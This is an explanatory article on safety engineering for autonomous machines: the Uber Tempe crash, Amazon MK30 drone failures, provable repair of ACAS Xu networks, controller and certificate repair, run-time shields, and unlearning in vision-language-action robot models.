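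People can reasonably object to recording so much. A household robot would film its owners all day, and its maker may fear that the logs will reveal trade secrets. Overwriting old data every few minutes unless an accident occurs would reduce the privacy problem, but the robot would have to detect the accident. Encryption can protect the logs, but if only the maker has the key, investigators will still depend on the maker for access, as they did with Cruise. The rules for recorders therefore have to specify who can read the data as well as what is recorded.

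### When the suspect is a trained network

Investigators could explain why Cruise's car pulled over more easily than why it accelerated towards the woman in the crosswalk. Engineers had defined categories of impact and a response to each, whereas the decision to accelerate came partly from a trained prediction network. The log recorded the network's output, but to find out which details had affected the prediction, investigators would have to run the network on many altered versions of the scene, such as ones with the woman walking more slowly or looking elsewhere.

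Another approach is to look for the training examples behind a failure. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this in robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it.

The method starts with a set of trial runs in which the robot succeeds or fails at a task. For each action in a run, it estimates whether a given demonstration made that action more or less likely. It then adds up these effects, weighted by the result of the run:

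influence of a demonstration ≈ average over runs of (result of the run × sum of its effects on the actions)

If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, a demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score. Engineers can inspect the demonstrations with the lowest scores, remove them and retrain the robot.

Robots trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by this method, could match the best existing results in simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark. The method produced similar gains on real robots and helped identify demonstrations that had taught a misleading association. These results support the method's rankings, because discarding two-thirds of the demonstrations at random would probably harm performance.

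These experiments do not establish that the method could explain a single road accident. The influence scores are estimates, the researchers averaged them over many runs, and the robots were performing manipulation tasks with far fewer training examples than a driving network uses. A dangerous action may also result from thousands of examples that each contributed a little, or from the absence of any example of a person lying in front of a bumper, which no ranking of the existing data can identify. Investigators would also need the training data, which is not in crash reports or event recorders and normally stays with the company under investigation.

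## Uber and Amazon: accidents after built-in safeguards were taken out

Cruise's fix limited a built-in behaviour that had injured a pedestrian, but other built-in behaviours protect people, and removing them can be dangerous. Uber switched off a test car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and in 2018 the car killed a woman. Amazon left a landing sensor out of a new delivery drone, and in 2024 two of these drones cut their motors in mid-air. In each case the remaining software made a mistake that the missing safeguard might have caught.

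### Uber's software and Volvo's brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. She died at the scene. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she kept looking down towards it.

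Volvo had fitted the car with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an imminent collision, and brake if the driver did not react. It worked when a person was driving and switched off when Uber's system took over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the two companies' reasons for switching it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

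Uber's software could also brake in an emergency, but within limits. If avoiding a collision needed a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second before acting. This delay, which Uber called "action suppression", was meant to stop the car from braking or swerving violently at false alarms. It also gave the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her when the second began. If, after the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

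| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 44 mph | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
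| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | She is a bicycle in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 1 | About 42 mph | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
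| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

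The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. At Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, longer than the time left. Even if the software had started braking at once, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph with the same maximum deceleration.

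Volvo's City Safety system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, with the system issuing a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of City Safety's range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

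The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. The evidence therefore suggests that the removal made the death more likely but was not the main cause.

Uber had removed another safeguard the previous autumn. Until then, a second employee had sat beside the operator and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made the note-taking simple enough for one person and stopped sending the second. This also removed someone who could watch the road and might have objected to a colleague watching television.

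### What Uber changed before testing again

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on 20 December 2018. After that, City Safety stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking.

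Uber also shortened the one-second delay in steps, checking the effect, before removing it. The new software could brake hard to reduce the force of a crash as well as to avoid one. It kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her.

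The first new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the delay existed to prevent false alarms at speeds up to 45 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 45 mph must decide to brake more than three times as far from the hazard as a car at 25 mph, when its sensors have less information.

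### Drones that "landed" at 200 feet

Amazon's MK30 drone drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet and lands only when it returns to base. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 returning from a practice delivery at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

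*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that false lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as being on the ground. It then shut down the propellers, as it should after a landing. A software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

The update's role is well supported. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Sources disagree about whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reported light rain and attributed the explanation to NTSB documents, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the final report records no rain in the area that day. If it was dry, the new software could misjudge altitude in more ordinary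 conditions than Bloomberg's account implies.

The previous model, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone touches down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of these three sensors detected one. The MK30 has no squat switches. Amazon has not explained why, but the prongs added weight and cost, and engineers may have thought them less important once the drone no longer had to be able to land in customers' gardens.

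Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the older system would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found other ways to do what the switches did, and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. That may be true overall, since Amazon's drones crashed at least eight times in 13 months around 2021, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*. But the critics have the stronger case on whether the switches would have prevented these crashes. At 200 feet nothing would have been pressing on the prongs, so under the rule the source described, two working switches would have outvoted the lidar.

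### The pause, the fix and later accidents

Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025. It told Drone News Africa that the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. Amazon said it stopped because dust around Phoenix could also distort the altitude readings, which suggests that the weakness extended beyond one faulty update.

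The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon said the drone now used several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but the company would not say how. Amazon apparently made the drone rely on agreement between sensors again, as it had with the squat switches, but without restoring the switches. The fix gives less protection if the same dust or rain can also cause wrong readings from the other sensors.

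During the pause, on 21 February 2025, Amazon tested whether an MK30 could land safely in an obstructed delivery area. Staff put a cart in the way and flew another drone overhead. The MK30 descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The report does not explain the ascent. One possibility is that the software failed to register that the drone had landed, the reverse of the December fault.

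The accidents that followed in commercial service mostly involved obstacles:

- On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the agency's records, shows that Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstructions at 6:58 a.m. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday.
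- On 18 November 2025 an MK30 cut an internet cable while taking off from a garden in Waco, Texas, and then made a controlled emergency landing.
- In February 2026 one struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon said it was investigating the cause.
- On 20 November 2026 one hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down on a roof, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. The FAA is investigating.

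None of the published accounts lists a false altitude reading as a cause, so the fix may have worked. But Amazon does not regularly publish its number of flights, so outsiders cannot estimate how rare the fault has become.

### Faults missing from the list

Amazon says its engineers prepare for accidents by listing the hazards and creating a test for each one. For example, they use software to stop a motor in flight to check that the MK30 can survive losing one. The method is sensible, but it covers only the hazards on the list. Stopping a motor by command also does not reproduce the jolt and tangled cable that may accompany the loss of a propeller in a real collision.

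A squat switch detects contact with the ground, so it can reveal a false altitude reading even if engineers did not anticipate the cause, whether rain, dust or a programming error. City Safety likewise reacted to a person in front of the car regardless of how Uber's software had classified her. Engineers who compare a safeguard like this with their list of known faults may find that newer parts already handle every entry and conclude that they can remove it, even though it can still protect against faults they have not thought of.

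A working safeguard can also hide those faults. If an MK27's lidar briefly reported a landing while the drone was still in the air, the switches would have shown that it hadn't landed, and the flight would have continued. Unless somebody was logging these mismatches, the engineers who designed the MK30 could have believed the lidar was more reliable than it was.

A long record without accidents after a safeguard is removed is weak evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary, because the removal may do no visible harm until something else changes. Amazon's MK30 drone flew without squat switches before the December 2024 update. Waymo's old rule about buses similarly caused no known trouble until new prediction software triggered it. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

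### When two controllers disagree

Uber had an engineering reason for switching off City Safety, because two systems that can each operate the brakes may work against each other. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the woman. In Volvo's simulation, City Safety starts braking a tenth of a second later. Braking and turning share a tyre's limited grip, so hard braking could have left too little for the swerve. A second system also adds its own false alarms.

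An arbitration rule, which settles in advance whose command the car follows, can deal with much of this. Suppose two systems make independent errors, each missing a share *m* of real hazards and raising false alarms at a low rate *f*. If either system may brake alone, the car misses only *m*² of the hazards but has about 2*f* false alarms. If both must agree, false alarms become very rare, but the car misses about 2*m* of the hazards. With *m* at 1 per cent, the car misses one hazard in 10,000 under the first rule and about one in 50 under the second.

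The better rule depends on which mistake is worse. For a car approaching a pedestrian, failing to brake is usually worse, so either system should be able to act alone. For a drone, cutting the power in the air by mistake is much worse than leaving the propellers running for a few seconds on the ground, so a shutdown should need agreement. The MK27's two-of-three rule also coped with a single broken sensor. If the lidar wrongly indicated a landing and each switch had a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck in, the drone would cut its power about once in every 500 false lidar readings. If the lidar failed to register a real landing, the two switches could still shut the motors down.

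These figures are too optimistic when one cause can mislead both systems, as darkness can with two cameras. An arbitration rule is also new software that can contain mistakes. But Uber and Volvo solved both the radar interference and the missing priority rule within nine months of the crash. The conflict was a reason to do that work before testing on public roads rather than test without the protection.

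### How to test a removal

Before removing a safeguard, engineers should list everything that depends on it, including human routines and other safeguards. At Uber, each decision relied on a protection that another decision had weakened. The software held back from emergency braking on the assumption that an attentive operator would step in, but Uber no longer put a second person in the car and rarely checked the videos that showed whether operators were watching the road.

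The list of faults will be incomplete, so the old safeguard should keep running for a while, with its output recorded but not acted on. If it would have stepped in when the new system did not, that is either a false alarm or a fault missing from the list. Uber had no such record because Volvo's safety module stored nothing about City Safety while that system was off.

Engineers can then replay past accidents and near misses with the safeguard removed. They should vary each case, as Volvo varied the woman's speed and angle, because software can pass the exact recording but fail when a pedestrian walks slightly faster. For a landing sensor, the replay should include ordinary flights in rain and dust, with lidar readings deliberately corrupted.

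A staged release limits the damage from whatever the replay misses. Amazon was right to test its update at a closed range, where the falling drones endangered no customers. But a staged release protects the next machine only if the first failure stops that machine from operating. The second drone in Pendleton lost power four minutes after the first, and in Tolleson the second drone left its base about seven minutes after the first had hit the crane. Automatically keeping every other drone on the ground after an unexplained loss of contact could have prevented the second collision with the crane.

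Each stage also needs a rollback, which is a way to undo the change. For software, that means keeping the previous version ready to install and testing that it still works with the current maps, settings and hardware. A software rollback cannot restore a part that the factory no longer fits. Amazon could have kept the squat switches on its first MK30s and compared them with the lidar over thousands of landings before deciding whether later drones needed them.

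## Repairing a neural network controller with a proof: the ACAS Xu experiments

Simulations and closed-course tests, like those that Volvo and Amazon ran, cover only a sample of situations, so they can miss a fault. For small neural networks, researchers can calculate a change to the weights and prove that it removes a particular fault for every input in a chosen region, tested or not. They often try these repairs on a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

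### Networks that approximate a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, its horizontal logic chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table.

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but it would have to be below about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. Ordinary training, which matched the scores as closely as possible, preserved only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories, because the two best scores are often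 nearly equal. Penalising errors that could change which advisory came first raised the share to between 90 and 94 per cent. In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures, so a departure from the table is not necessarily a fault. But nobody chose these departures, and engineers have to search for the harmful ones.

A later version uses 45 smaller networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

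These networks are research models, so the repair experiments did not fix a fault in any aircraft in service. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the ACAS Xu controller from the standards group RTCA as a set of lookup tables, and the networks as an alternative design. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system as table-based and proposes a way to shrink the tables without neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes similar public networks, HCAS and VCAS, as proof-of-concept versions inspired by early prototypes.

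### A rule as an inequality

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that tries either to prove that a network obeys a rule or to find an input that breaks it. One of its ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks covers encounters in which the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should then choose either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The lowest score wins in these networks, so for every input *x* in a five-dimensional region, the scores *s* must satisfy:

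min(*s*(clear), *s*(weak left)) < min(*s*(weak right), *s*(strong left), *s*(strong right))

A violation is any *x* in the region for which this is false. For example, if the scores were 0.3 for "clear of conflict", 0.2 for "weak left" and 0.1 for "strong left", the aircraft would unexpectedly be instructed to turn hard. The program took about 11 hours to find a real violation.

The weak-left rule concerns consistency, and because the aircraft are far apart vertically, breaking it would be more likely to cause an unnecessary turn than a collision. Some violations don't need repair. For example, 35 networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

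### Separating the switches from the sums

Each hidden unit in these networks is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Changing a weight can therefore change which inputs switch a unit on, as well as the size of the unit's output, so the network's output does not change in proportion to the weight. This makes the smallest repair extremely hard to calculate, and an earlier method could repair only three points even after running for days.

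Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by running two copies of the network side by side. The first copy keeps its original weights and decides which units are on. The second follows those decisions and computes the output, and the repair changes the weights in only one layer of this copy. The repair therefore can't switch any unit on or off, so the output for any given input changes in proportion to each weight change. Linear programming, a standard way to minimise a quantity under linear constraints, can then find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the rule, or prove that none exists.

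As an invented example, suppose a network with two units, A and B, sets a delivery robot's speed *y*, in km/h, from its distance *x*, in metres, to the nearest person:

A = max(0, *x*)
B = max(0, *x* − 2)
*y* = A + B

The speed must stay between 1 and 5 km/h at every distance from 1 to 4 metres. The network breaks this rule beyond 3.5 metres and reaches 6 km/h at 4 metres.

Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the weights on *x* in units A and B, in the second copy only. Unit B still switches on at 2 metres. Below that distance the speed is (1 + *a*)*x*, and above it the speed is (2 + *a* + *b*)*x* − 2. Both are straight lines, and a straight line that is within the limits at its two ends is within them everywhere in between, so four checks are enough to cover every distance.

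| Distance | Original speed | Speed with the changes | What the rule requires | Repaired speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 1 + *a* | *a* from 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Just below 2 m | 2 | 2 + 2*a* | *a* from −0.5 to 1.5 | 2 |
| Just above 2 m | 2 | 2 + 2*a* + 2*b* | *a* + *b* from −0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 m | 6 | 6 + 4*a* + 4*b* | *a* + *b* from −1.25 to −0.25 | 5 |

The first row rules out a negative *a*, and the last requires *a* + *b* to be −0.25 or lower. The smallest total change is therefore *a* = 0 and *b* = −0.25, which lowers B's weight from 1 to 0.75.

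This repair makes the speed jump between 2 and 1.5 km/h at a distance of 2 metres, because B still switches on there but has a new weight. It also lowers the robot's speed outside the region that the rule covers, from 18 to 15.5 km/h at 10 metres. In an ordinary network, the same weight change would have moved B's switching point to about 2.7 metres and avoided the jump. An engineer can work that out on paper for two units, but with 300 units the moving switching points make the calculation impractical. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, later developed a provable repair that keeps the network's original structure.

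### Ten slices in 21 seconds

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on the ACAS Xu network that breaks the weak-left rule, which has 13,350 parameters. Linear programming cannot handle the requirement "either clear of conflict or weak left", so at each point they required whichever of the two the original network had ranked higher. They also could not cover the whole five-dimensional region, because the method needs every boundary at which a unit switches on or off, and the available software could find these only in two dimensions for a network of this size. They therefore repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the region, each of which contained violations.

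The calculation took 21.2 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies the rule at every point on the ten slices. Only a change to the last layer worked. That layer comes after the final ReLU, so changing it can't switch any unit on or off. The calculation would therefore have been linear even without the second copy.

The researchers then tested the repaired network on other slices, using 5,466 points where the original network had broken the rule and 5,466 where it had been correct. They compared the repair with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

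| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations left, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct advisories spoiled, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | Stopped unfinished after 78 minutes |

Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations elsewhere but did far more damage. Even on its own training points, the number of errors rose from 3 to 181.

The proof covers only ten flat slices of a five-dimensional region. These slices have no volume, so a real encounter would almost never fall exactly on one. The practical benefit comes from the 5,176 violations that the repair corrected on other slices, but those corrections were only tested, not proved. The other 290 violations, about 5 per cent, remain as residual behaviour, so the repaired network still sometimes breaks the weak-left rule.

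### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even a proof for the full region would cover only one advisory at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the flight path and therefore the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed an approximation of this feedback loop. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

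Checking one step ahead is not enough to repair such a fault. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle in front at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs a gap of at least 10 metres to match the other vehicle's speed without hitting it. At a gap of 5 metres the two have not touched, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. The error occurred earlier, when the controller did not brake at 10 metres.

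Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a method that searches backwards for the earlier mistake. It calculates a set of states that includes every state the system could reach. If any of these states lead to a collision, it looks for a safer command at that step. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. A solver then combines the new commands into a single controller.

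ReachECO works on controllers that divide all possible states into cells and give one command per cell, so it can change the commands in selected cells and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers used trained controllers that run as logic circuits and added each repair as a small extra circuit.

They repaired five cruise-control systems in an average of 19 seconds each, starting only from the definition of a collision. The repairs changed about 13 per cent of the cells, and the proof covers driving for any length of time behind a vehicle at constant speed. Fine-tuning from the same starting information didn't make any of the controllers it was tried on fully safe, even in tests. In a docking task, ReachECO had to change less than 0.001 per cent of the cells.

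In a third task, Car2D, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without unsafe behaviour, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The violation could be real but rare, since 1,000 clean runs only put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. It could also be a false alarm, because the analysis overestimates which states the car can reach. After 39 cells were changed, the controller could be proved safe.

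All three tasks involve only a few quantities, such as distance and speed. The search takes a lot of computation when a mistake lies many steps before the accident. The proof also depends on the equations of motion, so a car whose brakes are weaker than in the model can crash even with a certified controller.

### When a new obstacle invalidates the proof

A controller's proof can also become invalid even though the controller hasn't changed, for example when someone leaves a new obstacle in a mine where a robot works. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the proof by repairing a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or lower wherever the robot starts and positive in every unsafe state. If no step can take the robot from a state with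 a number of zero or below to one with a positive number, the robot can never reach an unsafe state.

The researchers draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first keep an existing controller and use linear programming to recalculate the last layer of the certificate, which is a neural network. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box.

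Recalculating only the certificate does not change how the robot moves, so it can succeed only if the existing controller already avoids the obstacle. It failed for the first new obstacle in all four simulated systems, and the researchers had to adjust or retrain the controller.

The full method succeeded with five new obstacles in each system, while retraining from scratch usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit. The reported speed-up of 17.3 times is an average over the only three cases in which full retraining worked, where the speed-ups ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles were added, the repaired controllers scored 16.2 per cent lower on their tasks than the originals.

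### A school bus in pixels

All these methods need a rule written in terms of the network's inputs. That is manageable for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A rule such as "do not pass a loading school bus" is much harder to write for a driving network whose inputs are camera images. A colour image with a million pixels consists of three million numbers. The rule would need inequalities on those numbers that work as a perfect detector, separating images with a loading school bus from all others, and nobody knows how to write them.

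Sotoudeh and Thakur tried a simpler visual rule with a network that reads handwritten digits. They took pairs of clear and foggy images and required the correct answer for every mixture of the two, and so for every amount of fog in between. Repairing the network with 100 such pairs raised its accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5 to at most 65.5 per cent, so it still misread at least a third of them. They also repaired SqueezeNet, a photo-recognition network with 727,626 parameters, but that repair covered only a list of individual photos. Correcting all 752 of them lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 percentage points.

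Engineers could instead apply the bus rule after the recognition stage, requiring the car to stay still whenever the software detects a school bus with its signals on. A proof that the software follows this rule could exclude the fault in Waymo's first school-bus recall, but not a failure to recognise the bus's signals. An end-to-end network may have no separate recognition stage. Engineers would then be left with methods that offer no guarantee, such as approximate unlearning.

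### Blocking the command instead

A run-time filter, also called a shield, checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe. It leaves the network unchanged, so it can work with a network of any size and block dangerous commands that engineers had not found in advance. However, the behaviour remains in the network and is only overridden, as with the delivery robot's short cut across driveways.

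A filter has to look as far ahead as a repair does. In the cruise-control example, a filter that checked only the next tenth of a second would intervene when the gap was 1 metre, although the car needed 10 metres to slow down. The filter must be able to identify the states from which a collision is already unavoidable. Kresse and colleagues found that when these states were known, looking one step ahead was enough to repair their cruise-control systems, but for many machines nobody can calculate those states exactly. If engineers compensate by making the filter very cautious, it will cause more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay its emergency braking.

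Lv and colleagues compared their repairs with a filter over 200 runs. In one system with three new obstacles, the filter intervened 1,354 times, used 573 seconds of computing time and kept 97 per cent of the runs safe. The repair took 96 seconds, and all the runs succeeded. The gap was smaller in another system, where the filter took 159 seconds and succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, while the repair took 115 seconds and succeeded in all of them.

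The repair takes time only once, while the filter adds a little time to every run. If the filter adds the same amount each time, the repair takes less total time after about 33 runs in the first system and about 145 in the second. The developers of the repair method made this comparison and included only one filter design, but they acknowledge that filters suit obstacles that soon disappear.

A company can use both a filter and a repair. The filter can protect the machines while engineers work on the repair, and afterwards it can guard against dangerous commands for inputs outside the region that the proof covers.

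## Unlearning a behaviour in a trained robot, and whether it returns

Provable repair worked for the small ACAS Xu networks, but it is not feasible for robots that work from camera images and written instructions, whose networks often have billions of weights. Engineers can instead try unlearning, which means training the network further until it stops producing the unwanted behaviour. Several methods do well in tests run straight after this training, but it is much less clear whether the behaviour stays away once the maker compresses the network or trains it on something new.

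### One mistake with several possible sources

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, an openly available example with seven billion weights, learned from 970,000 demonstrations by real robots. Its image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the projector, converts those into a form that the language model, Llama 2, can process. Llama 2 combines them with the instruction and outputs the movement as tokens, the units it would otherwise use for pieces of words.

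*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a red cup when told to pick up a blue one. The image encoder may represent the two colours too similarly, or the projector may link the word "blue" to the wrong part of the picture. The language model may also have learned to reach for the cup in a certain position regardless of the instruction. These faults can occur together, so the robot may still make the same mistake after one of them is corrected.

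The researchers' own tests partly support this. The model still committed safety violations, such as moving towards the wrong object, in 12 per cent of test runs when they edited only the image encoder, 15 per cent when they edited only the projector, 8 per cent when they edited only the language model and 5 per cent when they edited all three. But the evidence that the encoder needed editing is weak, because editing just the projector and the language model gave 6 per cent, and results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between repeated experiments.

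Instructing a robot not to perform an action is not a reliable alternative to unlearning. In one simulated scene, *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) found that OpenVLA still performed actions it was told not to, and that failure detectors seldom flagged them.

### How VLA-Forget edits the network

The method starts from three sets of examples. The forget set contains the behaviour to remove, such as reaching for the red cup when told to take the blue one. The retain set contains behaviour to keep. The boundary set also contains behaviour to keep, but in scenes and with instructions that closely resemble those in the forget set, such as reaching for the red cup when told to take it. Without the boundary set, the network could avoid the mistake by never reaching for red cups.

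VLA-Forget changes only a few layers. In the image encoder and projector, it favours layers that strongly affect the forget set and can change without also making the retain set worse. In the language model, it uses a ratio:

significance of a layer = effect of its weights on the forget-set error ÷ effect of its weights on the retain-set error

As an invented example, a layer with an effect of 6 on the unwanted behaviour and 2 on other behaviour scores 3, while a layer with effects of 6 and 12 scores 0.5. Editing the second layer would do more damage to other behaviour. The method edits the highest-scoring layers, and edits another if too much of the unwanted behaviour remains.

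Training then makes the following sum as small as possible:

retain error + *a* × change in image features − *b* × forget error − *c* × distance from the old behaviour

The retain error rises if the network gets the retained actions wrong or if its outputs on them move away from the original ones. The image-feature term keeps the network's internal description of retained and boundary scenes close to the original. Because of the minus signs, the sum falls when the network gets the forget set wrong or when its outputs there move away from the original ones. The distance term is meant to prevent shallow forgetting, in which a small change hides the behaviour and another small change could bring it back. For OpenVLA, *a* and *b* were 0.7 and *c* was 0.8.

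The method has three stages. Training the image encoder first weakens the visual cue for the behaviour. Training the projector then breaks the link between that cue and the instruction, and training the upper layers of the language model suppresses the remaining tendency to act. If a change that helps forgetting would harm behaviour the robot should keep, an extra calculation removes the conflicting part of that change.

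All the changes go into adapters, which are small sets of extra weights beside the original ones, and the original weights stay frozen. The edit therefore takes little compute, at 60 training steps on a single graphics processor for OpenVLA, and is easy to undo. But removing the adapters restores the whole original network, including the unwanted behaviour, which stays dormant in the original weights until someone merges the adapters into them.

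The sum also has no term for what the robot should do instead. A language model that has forgotten an answer can output "I don't know", but a robot arm above two cups has to move somewhere or stay still, and the forget set specifies only the wrong movement. The robot learns the right movement from the retained examples, if they cover the situation.

### What the scores mean

Ranjan and Polyzou compared their method with four others on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. Gradient ascent, the simplest, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the error on the forget set. NPO is a gentler variant, while SSD and SalUn mainly change the weights that matter most to the forget set. In the table, higher scores for forgetting and retention are better, and task success and violations are percentages. The last two columns give results after the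 researchers stored the weights with 4 bits each.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Task success | Safety violations | Forgetting, 4-bit | Violations, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 72 | 23 |
| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 71 | 12 | 78 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 74 | 8 | 82 | 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 78 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

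Gradient ascent and VLA-Forget score the same on forgetting and violations, but gradient ascent cut task success to 40 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for VLA-Forget. A robot that fails at most tasks has fewer chances to do something dangerous, so gradient ascent's low violation rate is poor evidence that it removed the targeted behaviour.

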